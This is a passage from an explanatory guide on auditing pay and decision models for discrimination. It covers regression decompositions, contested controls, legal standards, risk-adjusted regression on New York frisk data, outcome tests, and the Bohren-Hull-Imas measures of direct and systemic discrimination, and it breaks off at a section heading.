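|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75 | $32 | $20 | $29 |
| Group B | 25 | $31 | $19 | $22 |

The groups are equally able, so the whole $7 gap comes from unequal treatment: $5 from promotions and $2 from the pay penalty. An auditor who controls for job title, with A as the reference group, gets an explained part of (0.75 − 0.25) × ($32 − $20) = $6 and an unexplained part of $1.

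As expected, the $5 from promotions now counts as explained, but half of the $2 penalty has disappeared too. The firm promoted only able members of B, so B's managers are more able than A's on average, and their extra pay for ability offsets part of the penalty. The same happens among clerks, because B's clerks include 25 able people whom the firm would have promoted if they had belonged to A. An auditor who only wanted to know whether the firm paid people equally for the same job, a reasonable question, would still get the wrong answer.

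### The dispute over premarket factors

One way to avoid bad controls is to use only characteristics that people have before they enter the labour market, which economists call *premarket factors*. Neal and Johnson (1996) took this approach in *The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences*. They objected to controls such as occupation, college education, marital status and actual work experience, because discrimination may affect workers' choices about them. Instead they used one score from the Armed Forces Qualification Test, the military aptitude test behind Fryer's figure of 72 percent.

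Neal and Johnson used a national survey that followed 12,686 young Americans, more than 90 percent of whom took the test in 1980. They kept only people born after 1961, who were 18 or younger at the time. Most of them had not yet started full-time work or college, so discrimination in either could not have directly affected their scores. The outcome was the participants' wages in 1990 and 1991, when they were in their late twenties.

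| Controls, besides age | Black-white gap in log wages, men | Black-white gap in log wages, women |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.244 | −0.185 |
| Years of schooling | −0.196 | −0.155 |
| Test score | −0.072 | +0.035 |

The test score accounted for nearly three-quarters of the men's gap and all of the women's, far more than years of schooling did. Neal and Johnson considered schooling a poor measure of skill because it reflects what pupils put in rather than what they learned. They concluded that the wage gap came mostly from the obstacles that Black children face in acquiring skills, although they also found some evidence of employer discrimination. They trusted the women's figures less because the data include wages only for women with jobs, and highly skilled minority women may be more likely to work than similar white women.

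As with Fryer's figure, the result does not show that the gap is fair. Family background accounted for roughly a third of the difference in test scores, and differences in Black and white children's school conditions accounted for some of the rest. Neal and Johnson's regression separates what happened before about age 18 from what happened afterwards, but it can't show who was responsible for what happened before.

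Lang and Manove (2006), in *Education and Labor-Market Discrimination*, used the same survey with wages from 1996 to 2000 and found that Black men got about 1.2 more years of education than white men with the same test score. If employers reward education, Black men should earn more than white men with equal scores, but they earned slightly less. When Lang and Manove controlled for education as well as the score, a gap of about 15 percent reappeared. Adding measures of school quality barely changed this gap.

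Lang and Manove imagine a labour market that pays Black workers what it pays similar white workers with one year less of education. Black workers respond by getting an extra year of education. An analyst who controls only for ability finds equal pay and may conclude that there is no discrimination, while one who also controls for education finds that Black workers earn less than equally educated white workers, by the return on one year of education. Lang and Manove think something like this happens. In their model, employers find it harder to judge the ability of Black workers and rely more on their education, which gives Black workers a reason to get more of it.

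In this case, adding a control that discrimination may have affected made the unexplained gap larger, so auditors can't assume that leaving out a suspect control is the cautious choice. It is less certain that the gap is as large as 15 percent. Neal and Johnson had also controlled for both schooling and the test score, and they estimated gaps of only 0.054 to 0.093 log points for men. The later wages may account for some of the difference, because the men's raw gap widened as they grew older.

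In *Labor Market Discrimination and Racial Differences in Premarket Factors*, Carneiro, Heckman and Masterov (2003) object to the idea of a premarket factor. Test scores depend partly on how much schooling people had completed when they took the test, and Black teenagers had completed slightly less than white ones. Neal and Johnson refused to control for schooling because people who expect discrimination may get less schooling, but the same reasoning makes the test score suspect. Carneiro and colleagues adjusted the scores to estimate what each person would have got after leaving school at the end of eighth grade. In their data, the original scores accounted for 76 percent of the men's wage gap in 1990, and the adjusted scores accounted for about half. With the adjusted scores, a gap for Black women also appeared.

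They consider this adjustment too severe, since differences in measured ability often appear by the age of one or two, long before children can have expectations about employers. Much like Neal and Johnson, they conclude that helping young children would do more than stricter enforcement in the workplace. But they also found that when the test is taken earlier, scores differ less and explain less of the wage gap. Calling a factor "premarket" therefore does not settle which cutoff date to use. In an audit of one firm, a sensible cutoff is the day each person first applied, because it keeps the firm's own ratings and promotions out of the controls.

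### Whether recorded differences are real

Some disputes about controls turn on facts that nobody can observe. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, distinguish the quality that really matters for a decision, which they call the *construct*, from the recorded measure of it. A university might want students who will succeed, for example, but have to train its model on whether past students graduated within six years. Yeom and Tschantz compare two assumptions about how the construct and the record are related:

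- *We're all equal*: the construct does not differ between groups, so any difference in the record comes from how people measured it.
- *What you see is what you get*: the record measures the construct accurately, so recorded differences are real.

Yeom and Tschantz object to a model when its output differs between groups by more than the construct does. They call this disparity amplification, which is different from a gap growing at a cut-off. In the example of the 200 job applicants, the recruiters' decisions and the new system's both had a 20-point gap. If the recruiters' decisions accurately recorded who was suitable, the groups differed in suitability by 20 points, and none of the new system's gap is excess. If the groups were equally suitable, all 20 points are excess. An auditor who thought that half of the recorded gap was bias would count 10 points as excess. Yeom and Tschantz consider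 the first two assumptions unrealistic and propose a range between them, with a parameter for how biased the record is.

Each assumption also leads to a different test of the model. If the groups are equal, the model should make favourable decisions at the same rate in both, a condition called *demographic parity*. If the record is accurate, Yeom and Tschantz recommend *equalized odds*, under which the model has the same rates of false positives and false negatives in both groups. If such a model accepts a share t of suitable people and a share f of unsuitable people in each group, the gap in acceptance between the groups is (t − f) times the gap in suitability, so it can't exceed the gap in suitability. People who agree about what discrimination is can still disagree about whether a model passes if they make different assumptions.

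An auditor has to make the same judgement about each control in a decomposition. They might trust a difference between groups in typing test scores but distrust one in managers' ratings. Even an accurate record can reflect unequal childhoods, as the aptitude scores did.

### What courts and legislators accept

American courts do not expect a regression to include every relevant factor. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service presented a regression estimating that they earned $331 less in 1974 than white employees with the same education, tenure and job title. The lower courts rejected it because it left out other factors, such as differences in what counties contributed to salaries. The Supreme Court held that a missing variable normally affects how much weight a regression deserves, not whether a court may consider it, though some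 regressions are too incomplete to be relevant at all. An employer who blames the gap on a missing factor would do well to add that factor and show that the gap disappears.

The case was also about an inherited inequity. The salary gap began when the service had separate branches for white and Black employees, before Title VII applied to it. The Court held that the service broke the law by continuing to pay the lower salaries afterwards.

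Lawyers call a control *tainted* if the employer's own discrimination may have influenced it. In *James v. Stockham Valves* (1977), the employer's analysis controlled for skill level and merit ratings, and a federal appeals court objected that any racial bias among supervisors would carry over into the results. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1988), a trial court accepted academic rank as a control in a study of women's pay because the university had shown that it did not discriminate in first appointments or promotions. Whether a court accepts job grades or ratings as controls thus seems to depend on the evidence about how the employer assigned them.

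In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff starts by showing that a practice has unequal effects. One common guideline is the four-fifths rule, which compares the groups' rates of favourable outcomes without any controls. With the North Carolina diploma figures, the ratio is 12 to 34, or about 35 percent, far below the guideline's 80 percent. The burden of defending a control such as the diploma then falls on the employer, which has to show that the requirement is related to the job. Even if the employer shows this, the plaintiff can win by proving that another method would serve the employer equally well with less unequal effects.

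Federal support for the disparate-impact doctrine has weakened. America First Policy Institute's *Equal Treatment & College Degree Barriers* argues, as many conservatives do, that a neutral standard should not be illegal when nobody intended to discriminate, and it sets out ways for agencies to limit the doctrine. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved to close complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. Workers kept the right to sue, because Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

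The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 will require employers with at least 100 workers to report pay gaps between women and men, including the gap within each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. An employer must carry out a *joint pay assessment* with workers' representatives if women's and men's average pay differs by at least 5 percent in any category and the employer has neither justified the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria nor corrected it within six months. The criteria for judging the value of work include skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions.

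The directive thus treats job category as a legitimate control when determining whether an assessment is required. If group A in the firm of clerks and managers were men and group B women, the gap would be 5 percent among clerks and about 3 percent among managers. The clerks' gap would reach the threshold, but the firm's unequal promotions would not trigger an assessment by themselves, even though they account for most of the overall gap of 24 percent. The directive is stricter about previous pay and bars employers from asking applicants about their pay history, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. An employer who matches an applicant's last salary can easily carry an old inequity into the new job.

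Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. By September only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had fully done so, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026). Trusaic's tracker, *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, last updated on 2 November, lists no other country with complete legislation. Sweden suspended implementation in March and wants to renegotiate the directive, while Germany does not plan to start its reporting duties until June 2028. The European Commission repeated in July that it would enforce the directive, but *Gender Pay Transparency Directive* (Davies, 2026) notes that it remains unclear how this will affect the late countries.

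### Justifying and reporting the controls

An auditor can't settle all these disagreements, but can show how much the results depend on them. The auditor should start by justifying each control in writing, before anyone runs a regression, so that nobody can choose controls for the results they give. The justification should state what the control measures, who recorded it and when, what evidence links it to job performance, and which question the auditor wants to answer. Two sentences may be enough for a typing test, but a manager's rating or a job grade needs evidence that the firm assigned it fairly, as academic rank did in *Ottaviani*.

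The auditor should then report several sets of controls, starting with none and adding the contested ones last. Suppose the firm of clerks and managers also has a reliable test of ability:

| Controls | Explained part | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $7 |
| Ability test | $0 | $7 |
| Ability test and job title | $5 | $2 |
| Job title only | $6 | $1 |

The first three rows are *nested*: each set of controls contains the one before it. The difference between two neighbouring rows is what the new control absorbs. Job title absorbs $5 when the auditor adds it after the test. In the last row, the auditor checks whether the order matters by adding job title first, and it absorbs $6. The test then absorbs −$1, which shows that B's employees are more able than A's in the same job, so their lower pay is harder to justify.

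The order in which controls are added matters in real data too. In Neal and Johnson's figures, controlling for schooling alone reduced the men's gap by 0.048 log points, but adding it after the test score hardly changed the gap. The auditor should therefore report how much of the gap each contested control accounts for when it is added first and when it is added last. Someone who accepts the firm's job titles can then use the unexplained $2, and someone who thinks the firm has to justify its promotions can use the $7.

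Controlling for every input to a group-blind model leaves none of the gap unexplained, so the auditor can learn more by removing the contested inputs one at a time and recording how much of the gap becomes unexplained. The firm then has to defend its use of any input that accounts for a large part of the gap, as seniority did in the promotion score.

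## Using a measured outcome as the control

Removing inputs one at a time shows how much of a gap each input accounts for, but not whether the firm was right to use it. Later results can help show whether it was. If senior people do better after promotion, for example, the firm has a reason to reward seniority. Jung and colleagues built *risk-adjusted regression* on this idea. It replaces the list of controls with one number, the estimated chance of the outcome that should justify the decision, such as repayment for a loan or finding a weapon for a police search. They call this chance *risk* even when the outcome is good.

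The method has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's risk from everything recorded before the decision, including group membership.
2. Compare how often members of each group get the decision at equal risk.
3. Check how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

A contested characteristic such as a diploma enters only through the risk estimate, so it counts only as far as it predicts the outcome. The cap that Ayres wanted therefore comes from the outcome records, so nobody has to argue for a particular one.

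Jung and colleagues use group membership to estimate risk in their test for discrimination because the same record can indicate different levels of risk in different groups. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, for example, so a model without gender overestimates women's risk. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel warn in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* that including race can hide discrimination by someone who uses race as a stand-in for facts they can't see.

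### The regression equation

For a yes-or-no decision, Jung and colleagues fit this equation:

Pr(decision = yes) = logit⁻¹(θ_group + g(risk))

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The analyst chooses g, a curve that describes how decisions depend on risk. The term θ_group is zero for the comparison group. For any other group, e raised to the power θ is the ratio of its members' odds of getting the decision to those of comparison-group members with the same risk. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

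Grossman and colleagues use a simpler linear form, in which the decision rate is α_group + γ × risk. With ordinary least squares, the gap then splits just as a pay gap does:

Y_A − Y_B = γ (R_A − R_B) + (α_A − α_B)

Here Y is a group's average decision rate and R is its average risk. The first term is the explained part and the second is the unexplained part, so this is a wage-gap decomposition with risk as the only control and one slope for both groups.

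### Frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City from 2008 to 2011. An officer may frisk a stopped pedestrian, meaning pat down their outer clothing, if the officer believes the pedestrian has a weapon. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people.

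To estimate risk, Jung and colleagues trained a model on the frisks from 2008 and 2009, using details such as the suspected crime, the place and the officer's stated reasons for the stop. They then applied it to everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011. These are the odds of a frisk relative to white pedestrians, from the 2019 version of their paper:

| Held equal | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
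|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | about 2.0 | about 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | about 2.0 | about 1.6 |

Controlling for everything in the records makes the disparity look small because they include items such as "furtive movements", which officers noted at different rates by race but which predict weapons poorly. Controlling for risk makes the disparity larger than the raw one because, on risk alone, officers should have frisked white people more often. An estimated 2.7 percent of the white people they stopped carried a weapon, compared with 1.5 percent of the Black people and 1.7 percent of the Hispanic people.

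Officers hardly responded to risk. They frisked more than 40 percent of even the lowest-risk people, while the riskiest had only about a 10 percent chance of carrying a weapon. The single figure for each group also averages over risk levels, and the gap between groups can reverse from one level to another. At low risk, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people of equal risk, but at high risk they frisked Black people more often, so a comparison of those two groups depends on how the analyst weights the risk levels.

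An officer may have noticed something that the form didn't record, such as a suspicious answer. To account for this, Jung and colleagues imagined an unrecorded yes-or-no factor that could as much as triple the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. They let it occur at any frequency in each racial group. Under all these assumptions, Black and Hispanic people remained more likely to be frisked than white people of equal risk. They based the limit of three on a trial with simulated stops, where they knew the true answer. When they deleted 20 recorded circumstances of each stop, the range of estimates still contained that answer.

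*Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, describes the later version of the method, in which the analyst instead picks a limit on the average error in the risk estimates. The software then finds the largest and smallest disparities consistent with both this limit and the recorded outcomes.

### A disparity without any use of race

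The simulated stops are also the best evidence that the method suits group-blind models. Jung and colleagues generated 10 million stops from the real records, setting each person's chance of a frisk using everything in the record except race, plus a little random noise. Black pedestrians' odds of being frisked were still 1.6 times those of white pedestrians with equal risk, and Hispanic pedestrians' odds were 1.7 times as high. The disparities arose because the simulated officers gave weight to circumstances that differed by race and had little to do with weapons.

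Jung and colleagues then analysed a sample of 100,000 stops both ways. When they controlled for every recorded circumstance, frisk rates were about the same for all three groups. This result correctly shows that the policy did not treat people differently by race, but it misses the policy's unjustified effect. Risk-adjusted regression gave almost exactly the true figures. An audit that controls for all the inputs of a group-blind hiring model will miss the same kind of disparity.

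### Becker's outcome test and its flaw

Another way to use outcomes is to compare them only among people who received a favorable decision, such as a loan. The economist Gary Becker proposed this *outcome test* as a way around missing controls. He reasoned that if Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably been lending only to exceptionally creditworthy Black applicants. The test doesn't require a list of applicants' characteristics, which makes it attractive when records are poor.

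The outcome test can find discrimination where there is none. In an example from Jung and colleagues, white applicants have either a 95 percent or a 50 percent chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99 percent or a 50 percent chance. The bank lends to everyone with at least a 90 percent chance. White borrowers then repay 95 percent of the time and Black borrowers 99 percent, so the test suggests that Black applicants faced a higher standard, although the bank used the same standard for everyone.

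Discrimination in the lending standard would show up among marginal borrowers, those who only just qualified, but a repayment rate averages over all borrowers, including those who easily qualified. This problem is called *infra-marginality*. Risk-adjusted regression avoids it by comparing people at the same level of risk.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) analyzes 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and finds that infra-marginality can make outcome tests misleading in practice. Its alternative jointly estimates each group's distribution of risk and the standard applied to that group. The results depend on the form of the statistical model as well as the data.

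Gaebler and Goel (2024) propose a simpler fix in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. They infer that a group faces a higher standard only if its members get loans less often *and* repay them more often. They prove that this inference is correct under one main condition, which is that a group's share of applicants must only rise or only fall as the chance of repayment rises. The loan example breaks this condition. The higher-risk applicants come from both groups, but the Black share drops to zero among applicants with a 95 percent chance of repayment and rises to 100 percent among those with a 99 percent chance. If fewer Black applicants were in the creditworthy category, even the combined test would wrongly indicate that the bank discriminated. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition holds approximately in data on lending, law schools, bail and policing. Applied to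 2.8 million police stops in California, their test indicated widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

Infra-marginality also affects error rates, which many audits of models report. Grossman and colleagues imagine a judge who knows which defendants have a 10 percent chance of breaking the terms of their release and which have a 40 percent chance. The judge releases the low-risk defendants and detains the rest. In the first group, 30 of 100 defendants are high-risk, and in the second, 40 of 100 are. Among defendants who would have kept to the terms, the judge releases 78 percent in the first group and 69 percent in the second, though the rule is the same for both. To equalize these rates, the judge would have to detain some low-risk people or release some high-risk ones. This is a serious objection to requiring equalized odds of every model, at least when the recorded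 differences in risk are real.

### Auditing a model's scores

An auditor of a promotion model needs records of how people did after promotion. The auditor trains an outcome model on part of these records, uses it to estimate everyone else's chance of success, and regresses the promotion model's scores on that estimate and on group membership. The outcome model has to be separate from the promotion model because, if the auditor used the promotion score itself as the estimate of success, people with equal estimates would have equal scores and the unexplained part of the score gap would be zero.

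In the earlier promotion formula, a test point counted twice as much as a point of seniority, and A's 3-point lead came entirely from seniority. Suppose each point on the test raises the chance of success by 4 percentage points. The split then depends on how much seniority helps, as the table shows for a case in which test results and seniority are unrelated within each group and vary equally:

| Rise in the chance of success per point of seniority | Explained part | Unexplained part |
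|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1 percentage point | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| None | 0 | 3.0 |

If the effect of seniority on success is 2 percentage points, the formula weights seniority and the test in proportion to their effects on success, and the whole gap is justified. If the effect is 1 percentage point, members of A are 3 percentage points more likely to succeed on average. The regression assigns 0.53 points of score to each of those percentage points, which explains 1.6 points of the gap. The formula then gives seniority about twice the weight that its effect on success justifies, and the unexplained part of the gap measures how much group B loses as a result. An ordinary decomposition could only include seniority as a control or leave it out.

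The auditor can analyse the final decisions in the same way, but a cut-off makes the chance of promotion jump at one level of risk. A straight line would fit this jump badly, so Jung and colleagues recommend sorting people into bands of risk.

A plaintiff may need to show that the firm had a better option, and a disparity at equal risk does not prove that it did. To look for better options, Grossman and colleagues rank people by estimated risk and try different cut-offs. They studied about 1.5 million stops in California in 2022, in which officers chose to search 20 percent of the Black people they stopped, 15 percent of the Hispanic people and 9 percent of the white people. For most of the ten largest agencies, they estimated that a simple points rule would find at least as much contraband with fewer searches and a smaller racial disparity. An auditor could test alternative promotion formulas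 in the same way.

### When only selected people have outcomes

Police know whether someone had a weapon only if they searched them, and a firm knows how someone performs only if it hires them. To estimate outcomes for everyone else, the analyst has to assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would have the same average outcomes whether or not they were selected. Experienced recruiters would probably dispute that, since interviews are meant to reveal what an applicant's file doesn't show.

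Suppose applicants in both groups have identical files. Half of each group interviews well and would succeed in the job 80 percent of the time, while the other half would succeed 40 percent of the time. A manager hires everyone in A but only the good interviewees in B. The groups are equally qualified, with an average chance of success of 60 percent, but 60 percent of the hires from A succeed and 80 percent of those from B do. An outcome model that uses group membership will therefore give every applicant in B an 80 percent chance, including the half whom the manager rejected. As with Rambachan and Roth's biased decision-makers, B looks better qualified than A, and the audit will exaggerate an already large disparity. If the manager had applied the same interview standard to both groups, the estimates would have been too high by the same amount in each, and the comparison between them would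 still have been valid.

Leaving group membership out of the outcome model would fix this example, because everyone would get the same estimate, but it would also bring back the error about women's risk of reoffending. Running the audit both ways is a check that takes little extra work. Grossman and colleagues did this for race and gender in California and got similar results.

The inputs can be selectively recorded too. Californian officers usually noted signs such as "evidence of a crime" only when they searched someone, so Grossman and colleagues had to assume that such signs were generally absent in the other stops. Sometimes a whole encounter is missing. The *13th Report and Submission Letter* (2023) from the NYPD's court-appointed monitor shows that frisk rates no longer differed significantly by race in the recorded stops. After an adjustment for stops that officers had failed to document,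 Black people appeared about 8 to 14 percentage points more likely to be frisked between 2016 and 2019.

### When the outcome carries past bias

Outcome data can be complete and still record the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex medical needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

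An auditor who used cost as the outcome could easily have passed this algorithm. If it predicted costs accurately, Black and white patients with equal expected costs had equal scores, and a risk-adjusted regression would have found little or no unexplained racial gap in scores. With illness as the outcome, the same regression would have shown a large disparity. The sensitivity step would not have helped, because it addresses only errors in predicting the chosen outcome, not the choice of outcome.

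More data may not help either. Grossman and colleagues cite research showing that when a record of outcomes is less accurate for one group, a risk model can improve by ignoring some of its inputs. For instance, if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, an offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that predicts arrests will use the neighbourhood to predict police attention as well as crime.

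In hiring, the historical label is the worst outcome to control for, because using it assumes that the recruiters were right. Managers' ratings are better only if the managers were fair, and sales figures depend on who got the good territories. It makes sense to repeat the regression, each time controlling for an outcome that different people recorded. If the disparity disappears only when managers' ratings are the control, the auditor should examine the ratings before clearing the model.

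## Separating present treatment from inherited disadvantage

A model can give equally qualified people different scores for two reasons. It may respond to group membership, through a name or a gender field, or it may treat everyone alike but work from files that earlier decisions made unequal. Risk-adjusted regression combines both effects. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) measures them separately with a decomposition that reverses the usual wage-gap decomposition.

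A pay study starts with the raw gap, subtracts the part that recorded characteristics explain, and treats the remainder as a possible sign of discrimination. Bohren and colleagues instead start with the gap between equally qualified people and subtract present discrimination, which they measure directly, usually with an experiment. The remainder is the effect of discrimination elsewhere.

### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

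*Direct discrimination* is different treatment because of group membership itself, with all other observed characteristics held fixed. *Total discrimination* is the difference in average treatment between equally qualified members of two groups. *Systemic discrimination* is the part of that difference caused by other discriminatory decisions that shaped people's characteristics.

Let M(g, f) be the average decision when the decision-maker sees a name from group g on files from group f, counting only people who are equally qualified. Then:

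M(A, A) − M(B, B) = [M(A, A) − M(B, A)] + [M(B, A) − M(B, B)]

The left side is total discrimination. The first bracket keeps A's files and changes the name, so it measures direct discrimination. The second keeps B's name and changes the files, so it measures systemic discrimination. An auditor could instead start by changing the name on B's files, and the split might differ, just as the split in a pay study can change with the reference group. The auditor could also average the two versions.

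In a pay study, the second bracket would count as explained. Here we assume the people are equally qualified, so the difference in their files doesn't justify treating them differently, and the same number counts as discrimination.

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, the October 2024 manuscript of the article, give an invented example about cancer screening. A nurse writes down each patient's history, and a doctor reads it and decides whether to recommend a test. Three economists look for racial discrimination:

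- One gives doctors identical files for Black and white patients, and finds that doctors recommend the test slightly less often for the white patients.
- Another has patients tell nurses identical histories. Nurses describe the white patients' histories in more serious terms, and white patients end up slightly more likely to get the recommendation.
- The last compares patients who have the same true cancer status. White patients are now much more likely to get the recommendation, partly because Black patients less often know whether their parents or grandparents had cancer.

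None of them has made a mistake. The doctor seems to correct for some of the nurses' bias, which is why the first result is in the opposite direction. The economists use different reference qualifications, the measures for deciding whether two patients count as equal.

In hiring, the main choices are these:

| Two people are equally qualified if they have the same... | Total discrimination then includes |
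|---|---|
| File | Direct discrimination only |
| Present ability to do the job | Also anything that makes equally able people's files look different |
| Ability at some earlier date | Also skills that people lost or never gained because of discrimination since then |
| (Everyone counts as equal) | The whole raw gap |

Most experiments on discrimination use the first definition. Risk-adjusted regression uses the second, with an outcome such as job performance as a proxy for ability. The diploma rule in *Griggs* was systemic rather than direct discrimination against Black employees who could do the job.

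### How earlier discrimination gets into a file

Systemic discrimination can be *informational*, when equally productive people present different evidence of their productivity. Sometimes the evidence looks better for one group. Black defendants are less likely to have a clean criminal record than white defendants who pose the same risk of misconduct before trial, and unequal policing can produce that difference. A judge who knows this can give less weight to Black defendants' records, although that is direct discrimination in their favor. A group-blind model can't make this correction because it has no data on the defendant's race.

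In other cases the evidence is less precise for one group. If a firm designed its aptitude test around men, the scores may poorly predict how well women will do the job. Adjusting the decision rule can't fix that, so the firm needs a better test for women or has to ignore some of what it knows about men.

Systemic discrimination can also be *technological*, meaning that discrimination has changed productivity. If managers gave members of B less training, they may now be worse at the job. An audit that uses present productivity as the reference qualification does not count this discrimination, even if the unequal training was recent.

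Expecting discrimination can have the same effect. The December 2023 revision of *Systemic Discrimination*, a working paper by Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), describes a laboratory experiment in which two companies paid participants according to a noisy signal of their effort. One company paid members of one group less for the same effort. Participants who expected this worked less hard, so they also earned less from the other company, which paid both groups by the same rule.

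### The iterated audit

Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with invented résumés was a *correspondence study*, which measures direct discrimination in one decision. The *iterated audit* extends this to a series of decisions, such as hiring for a first job and then for a second.

To measure discrimination across a series of decisions, a researcher has to measure how earlier decisions affect later ones, not just add up the direct discrimination at each step. Suppose firms discriminate when they hire interns. If later employers ignore internships, this doesn't affect later hiring, but if they hire almost nobody without one, even a small bias in choosing interns can greatly affect who gets hired later. One way to measure this is to estimate how each possible first decision affects the second. When there are too many possibilities, the researcher can instead give the second decision-maker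 realistic files that already contain the results of the first decision.

The journal article reports one experiment of each kind. The figures below are from the 2024 manuscript. In the first experiment, Bohren and colleagues sent applications to car-industry firms under distinctively white or Black names.

| Callback rate | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
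| One earlier job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

A conventional study of experienced applicants would have found only the 4 points. But Black applicants had a harder time getting a first job, and how much harder depends on how many firms are hiring nearby. A survey of 107 hiring managers suggested that 55 percent of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to a job offer. If the outcome of each application is independent, about 14 percent of white and 7 percent of Black applicants get a first job where there is one opening. With eight openings, the median in the experiment's locations, the figures are about 70 and 45 percent. With fifty, nearly everyone in both groups gets a first job.

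Systemic discrimination in the second round is therefore largest in medium-sized markets. Bohren and colleagues estimate that it made up nearly half of total discrimination at the median. That share is less certain than the callback rates because it also depends on the survey and on a model of job search. The evidence that experience narrows the racial gap is also fairly weak, since the difference between the two gaps was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

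The other experiment is about recommendation letters for jobs in science and technology. Bohren and colleagues had a language model write letters from identical résumés under men's and women's names. Its letters differed in ways that researchers had already found in letters by people: "Matthew independently spearheaded projects", whereas Emily "reliably developed and maintained" software. Then 296 hiring managers each rated four fictitious candidates, drawn from three sets of materials:

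1. a man's name with a letter written for a man;
2. a woman's name with the same letter, changing only the name and pronouns;
3. a woman's name with a letter written for a woman.

The managers gave each candidate a hiring likelihood from 1 to 10 and an expected hourly wage. The gaps below are in percent of a standard deviation, with positive numbers favouring men. The direct row is calculated by subtraction.

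| Sets compared | What the gap measures | Hiring likelihood | Expected wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Total discrimination | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| 1 and 2 | Direct discrimination | 2.0 | −11.3 |
| 2 and 3 | Systemic discrimination | 26.6 | 42.7 |

Neither direct effect was statistically significant. Almost the whole disadvantage came from the letters, and the managers would have passed an ordinary name-swap test.

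Bohren and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for how much each letter used the language of ability, leadership, independence and standing out. Those controls explained very little of the gap, and women's expected wages were still 12.80 lower. An auditor doing a normal decomposition would have left nearly all of the gap unexplained and might well have blamed the managers for treating women differently. The experiment shows that the managers were responding to something in the letters that the word counts missed. An auditor of a model that reads free text could make the same mistake.

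Bohren and colleagues used the three sets differently in their 2023 working paper. Hiring managers rated résumés with white or Black names, and the work histories reflected the unequal treatment that sociologist Devah Pager had found in an earlier field experiment. Total discrimination was about 20 percent of a standard deviation, and the direct part was again small and insignificant. The managers had been told about Pager's findings and how the work histories came to differ, but they still marked the Black applicants down for having less experience. Telling a recruiter that a model's scores reflect past discrimination may not help much either.

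### Measuring the parts in a trained model

A model is easier to test than an employer, because an auditor can run it on the same file as often as they like. The procedure has three steps:

1. Change only the group markers in each file, such as the name, pronouns or gender field, and record how the score changes. The average change is the direct part.
2. Compare the original scores of equally qualified members of the two groups. The gap is the total.
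3. Subtract the direct part from the total. The remainder is the estimate of the systemic part.

The first step is unnecessary for a model that receives only a table of characteristics without group membership, because the direct part is zero by construction. The step is worth doing for a language model that reads whole résumés, because it usually sees the applicant's name. The auditor has to decide what counts as a marker of group membership. Playing on a women's rugby team, for example, reveals gender but also provides other information about the applicant.

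Suppose a firm uses a language model to score applicants, and the auditor counts people as equally qualified if they did equally well on a work-sample test that the model doesn't see. Among applicants with the same test result, members of group A average six years of experience and members of group B average four, because earlier employers turned B's members away more often. The model gives every applicant 40 points, then adds 5 points per year of experience if the name on the application suggests group A, or 4.5 if it suggests group B.

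| | With A names | With B names |
|---|---|---|
| A's files (6 years) | 70 | 67 |
| B's files (4 years) | 60 | 58 |

Total discrimination is 70 − 58 = 12 points. Changing the names on A's files lowers their scores by 3, so the direct part is 3 and the systemic part is 9. Changing the names on B's files instead gives a direct part of 2 and a systemic part of 10. Either way, a name-swap test alone would detect no more than a quarter of the disadvantage. If the firm removed the names and the model then scored everyone by the rule it uses for A, a gap of 10 points would remain.

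The 9 points are the two missing years of experience multiplied by the 4.5 points the model gives each year. The 4.5-point weight can also be inherited. If the model learned to overvalue experience from recruiters who favoured A, as the wage model did in the first example, the 9 points include that excess, even though it does not come from what earlier employers did to candidates' records.

The subtraction also puts every error in the total into the systemic part. If the work-sample test is noisy, two people with equal results may differ in ability, and some of the 9 points could reflect that difference. The remainder is evidence of inherited discrimination only if the reference qualification has removed the other differences. An auditor who calls it "systemic discrimination" without checking this makes much the same mistake Oaxaca made with the unexplained part of the pay gap.

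### Paired tests of job boards and language models

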